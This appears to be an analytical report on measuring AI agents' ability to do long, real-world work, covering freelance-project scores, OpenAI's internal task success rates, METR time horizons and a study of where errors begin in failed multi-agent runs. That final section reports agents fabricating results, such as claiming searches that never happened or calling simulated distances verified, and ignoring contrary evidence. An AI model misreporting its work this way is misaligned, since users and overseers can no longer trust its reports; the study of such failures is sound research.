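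The best agent scored 2.5% when the index was released. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports scores of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The Decoder reports 16.1% for Fable 5, a difference of less than one project. The newer models ran in stronger harnesses, so better models explain only part of the sixfold rise.

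This result is compatible with Epoch AI's, since an agent with a 15.8% chance of doing acceptable work on each task would fail 11 tasks in a row about 15% of the time. The result is harder to reconcile with some benchmark scores. Fable 5 completed 51% of tasks in EnterpriseOps-Gym, and GPT-5.5 solved 24% of the public tasks in Agents' Last Exam, about four times its rate on the freelance projects. Part of the difference comes from the type of work, since many freelance projects are visual and agents tend to avoid graphical programs. The standards also differ, since a program that checks a drawing's dimensions will accept an ugly drawing that a client would send back.

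Model rankings are more consistent across benchmarks than scores are. Opus 4.8 also beat GPT-5.5 on EdgeBench and scBench-Long. GPT-5.5 did better on E-Commerce Bench, but its profits varied so much between runs that its lead may be due to chance.

### Research tasks inside OpenAI

Epoch AI gave models a fixed set of tasks, whereas OpenAI observes the tasks its researchers choose to delegate. It reported new results on November 18 in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents completed these shares of tasks without human intervention:

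| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents succeed less often on longer tasks, and the decline is as gradual as it is on benchmarks. If the risk of failure per hour were constant, October's success rate would have fallen from 46% to 21% (0.46²) instead of 35%. The type of task made a larger difference than its length. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without help in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. In EnterpriseOps-Gym, success rates also varied widely between departments.

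METR's curve can convert the October figures into a time horizon. Taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as typical lengths for the two groups gives β = 0.66 and a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours. This is only a rough estimate, because a curve with two parameters always fits two points exactly. METR's November suite gave a horizon of about a week for recent models, which is roughly 18 times as long if a week means 40 hours. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, forecast that AI could automate month-long tasks if the paper's results generalized to real software work.

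This doesn't mean METR's measurements are 18 times too high. A researcher's request may be vaguer than the suite's exact instructions. The same task would also count as shorter in OpenAI's estimates if they assume someone who knows the code, which METR's times don't. A researcher may also step in only to save time, so an intervention doesn't prove the agent would have failed. According to the September post, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months involved at least one intervention. Human help is thus a normal part of long tasks, but most benchmarks exclude it.

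The rise since March is also hard to interpret because, as OpenAI cautions, researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. If they learned to choose tasks that agents handle well, the success rate would rise even if the agents had not improved. If they gave better agents harder tasks, the rate would understate the improvement. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, a study of Codex users by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, found that the share of individual users who submitted at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours had grown nearly tenfold since the start of 2026. That share counts users whether or not the agent completed the task.

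OpenAI also grades its own agents. In the September analysis, it used an AI classifier to judge whether each task had succeeded and excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. If, for example, 30 of 100 tasks were uncertain and agents succeeded in 46% of the other 70, the success rate across all 100 could be anywhere from 32% to 62%. OpenAI updated its method for the November figures, so they are not directly comparable with the September ones.

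Other companies' figures have similar weaknesses. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad request under supervision. Claude itself produced some of the underlying ratings. METR assessed Anthropic's progress from outside, but Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative.

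In interviews, OpenAI's researchers described its agents less favorably than the agents' success rates suggest, criticizing their research judgment and complaining about "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas they discussed for GPT-6 Astra, but said Codex had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. If they are right, agents' contribution to research ideas may be growing faster than benchmarks with preselected questions can show.

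### Where errors enter

Success rates don't show when a task went wrong. Wang, Wen and colleagues looked for the original error in 95 failed runs by multi-agent systems, most of which were trying to answer research questions. Claude read each run in full and recorded the earliest mistake that contributed to the final failure.

In the question-answering runs, the median error began 18% of the way through. Of all 95 errors, 42% were wrong decisions made despite adequate information, and 26% were fabrications, such as reporting a search that never took place. In 68 runs, evidence against the mistaken belief appeared before the failure, but agents acted on it in only 7. They never mentioned it in 41 runs, and in 19 they acknowledged it and carried on. For example, one agent noted that the distances to several gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

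Lee found that successful and failed runs of the same task diverge only in the second half. An early false belief could produce this pattern if it does no visible harm until later steps depend on it. Wang, Wen and colleagues found that agents kept and reused an incorrect belief or result in 74 of 95 runs, yet HORIZON's judge attributed only 0.1% of operating-system failures to accumulated errors. HORIZON's low figure probably reflects how its judge sorted failures rather than how rarely early errors spread.

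The study of 95 runs does not show how often agents repair their errors. It includes only failed runs and records an error only if it contributed to the failure, which a fully repaired error would rarely do. This selection may explain why no response in the 95 runs fully removed the error, whereas agents in LH-Bench corrected 70% of theirs.

Many failures were unrelated to the agents' reasoning. Among 58 runs of one system, 26 ended when the model provider's content filter stopped the coordinating agent. In 25 of these, the harness then submitted a final answer that no agent had written. Human annotators of the original dataset blamed a different agent for 21 of those 25 failures, so anyone using these labels to improve agents would have tried to fix the wrong component.

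The evidence about when failures begin is also limited. The question-answering runs had a median of 33 steps in one group and 9 in the other, far fewer than in most of the long benchmarks. People had separately marked the decisive mistake in the same runs, and their choice was within one step of Claude's in 59% of cases. Claude chose an earlier step than they did in 37 of 88 runs, partly because it was looking for the first error, while they marked the step whose correction would have prevented the failure.

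Wang, Wen and colleagues estimate that restoring an agent's own earlier state would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In most of the others, the agent would have resumed with the same faulty plan or instructions. They think an independent judge that reads the neglected evidence could have caught the problem in 70 runs, but they did not rerun any of them with one. They found no run in which an error affected a system outside the task, so the sample can't show what happens when an early mistake leads to a payment or an email before anyone notices, the kind of error a company would find hardest to undo.
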